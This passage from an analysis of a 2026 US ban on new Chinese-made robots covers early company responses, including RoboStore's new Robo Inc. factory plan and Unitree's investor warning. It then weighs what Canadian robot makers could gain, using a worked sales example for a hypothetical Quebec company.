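Four months is too short to judge the ban by sales figures, so the clearest early effects are in companies' plans.

RoboStore, the main American distributor of Unitree's robots, has decided to become a manufacturer. On August 10 it launched Robo Inc., which plans a 66,000-square-foot factory on Long Island, New York. The Robot Report's *RoboStore launches Robo Inc. to help U.S. organizations deploy robots* (2026) says the company expects the factory to be fully operational by the first quarter of 2027.

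The ban sped up these plans, according to Ars Technica's *US distributor of China’s most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026), but Robo Inc. had already spent a year working on them in secret. It is unclear whether the factory's robots will count as American. Robo Inc. says it will combine global supply chains with American production, but robots assembled mainly from Chinese parts would fail the test.

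Unitree remains in the American market. On July 31, it warned investors that its future models might be unable to enter the United States, but said its main current products remained authorized, according to Ma (2026), in *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*, published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. RoboStore is still selling its existing stock and servicing the robots it has sold.

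In early August, the technology news site The Information reported that American start-ups were carrying robot parts from China in their luggage. The widely repeated story shows how much the start-ups depend on Chinese parts, but they were probably not responding to the ban, which does not cover parts sold on their own. They were more likely trying to avoid tariffs, Chinese export controls or slow shipping.

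### What Canadian makers could gain

The ban removes new Chinese robots from the American market, which could help Canadian companies that can still sell there. Stieler sees opportunities for robot makers in allied countries that move production to the United States or win an exemption. A company that keeps its production in Canada and has no exemption has much less to gain.

Avidbots, for example, can almost certainly keep selling its authorized floor-cleaning robot. It gains little at first, because its Chinese competitors can also keep selling their authorized robots. Some customers may switch to Avidbots as those models age, but its own robot is aging too. American competitors such as Tennant, whose cleaning machines run software from the American company Brain Corp, can launch new robots if they build them in the United States with enough American parts.

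The hypothetical Quebec company sells 400 floor-scrubbing robots a year in the United States. Suppose Chinese companies sell 600 similar robots a year there, and half of those sales disappear by 2029 as their models go out of date. If the Quebec company won a fifth of the lost sales, it would sell 60 more robots a year. But if its own aging model lost half its customers, the company would lose 200 sales a year, and it would need to win two thirds of the lost Chinese sales to break even.

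If the company opens an American plant and its new robot passes the parts test, however, it could keep its 400 sales and might well win more than 60 of the Chinese companies' sales, because they would have no new model to compete with its own. The extra factory jobs would be in the United States. In the worst case IDC forecasts, the United States buys 43 percent fewer professional and commercial robots in 2030 than it would have without the ban. A company with new models could fill part of that gap, though some customers would not buy at the higher price.

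An exemption could bring similar gains to a company that keeps some production in Canada. ChinaTechNews reports that the FCC's recent bans have effectively shut out Chinese manufacturers, so Canadian companies with an exemption could sell new models without competing against new Chinese ones. The exemption would be worth much more than an old authorization, but the companies would still have to pay for the American production they promised.

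TP7 has no authorized robot, so it cannot benefit from the loss of Chinese competitors until it builds in the United States or gets an exemption. Canadian software companies have better prospects. IDC expects more foreign robot makers to pair their machines with independent American software to stay in the US market. Autonomique, which has an office in California, might win some of that business if customers consider it American enough.

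Any gains in the United States may come with losses in Europe if Chinese makers send more robots there. A Canadian start-up with no engineers in Europe would have the same weakness as its Chinese rivals, and its robot would usually cost more.
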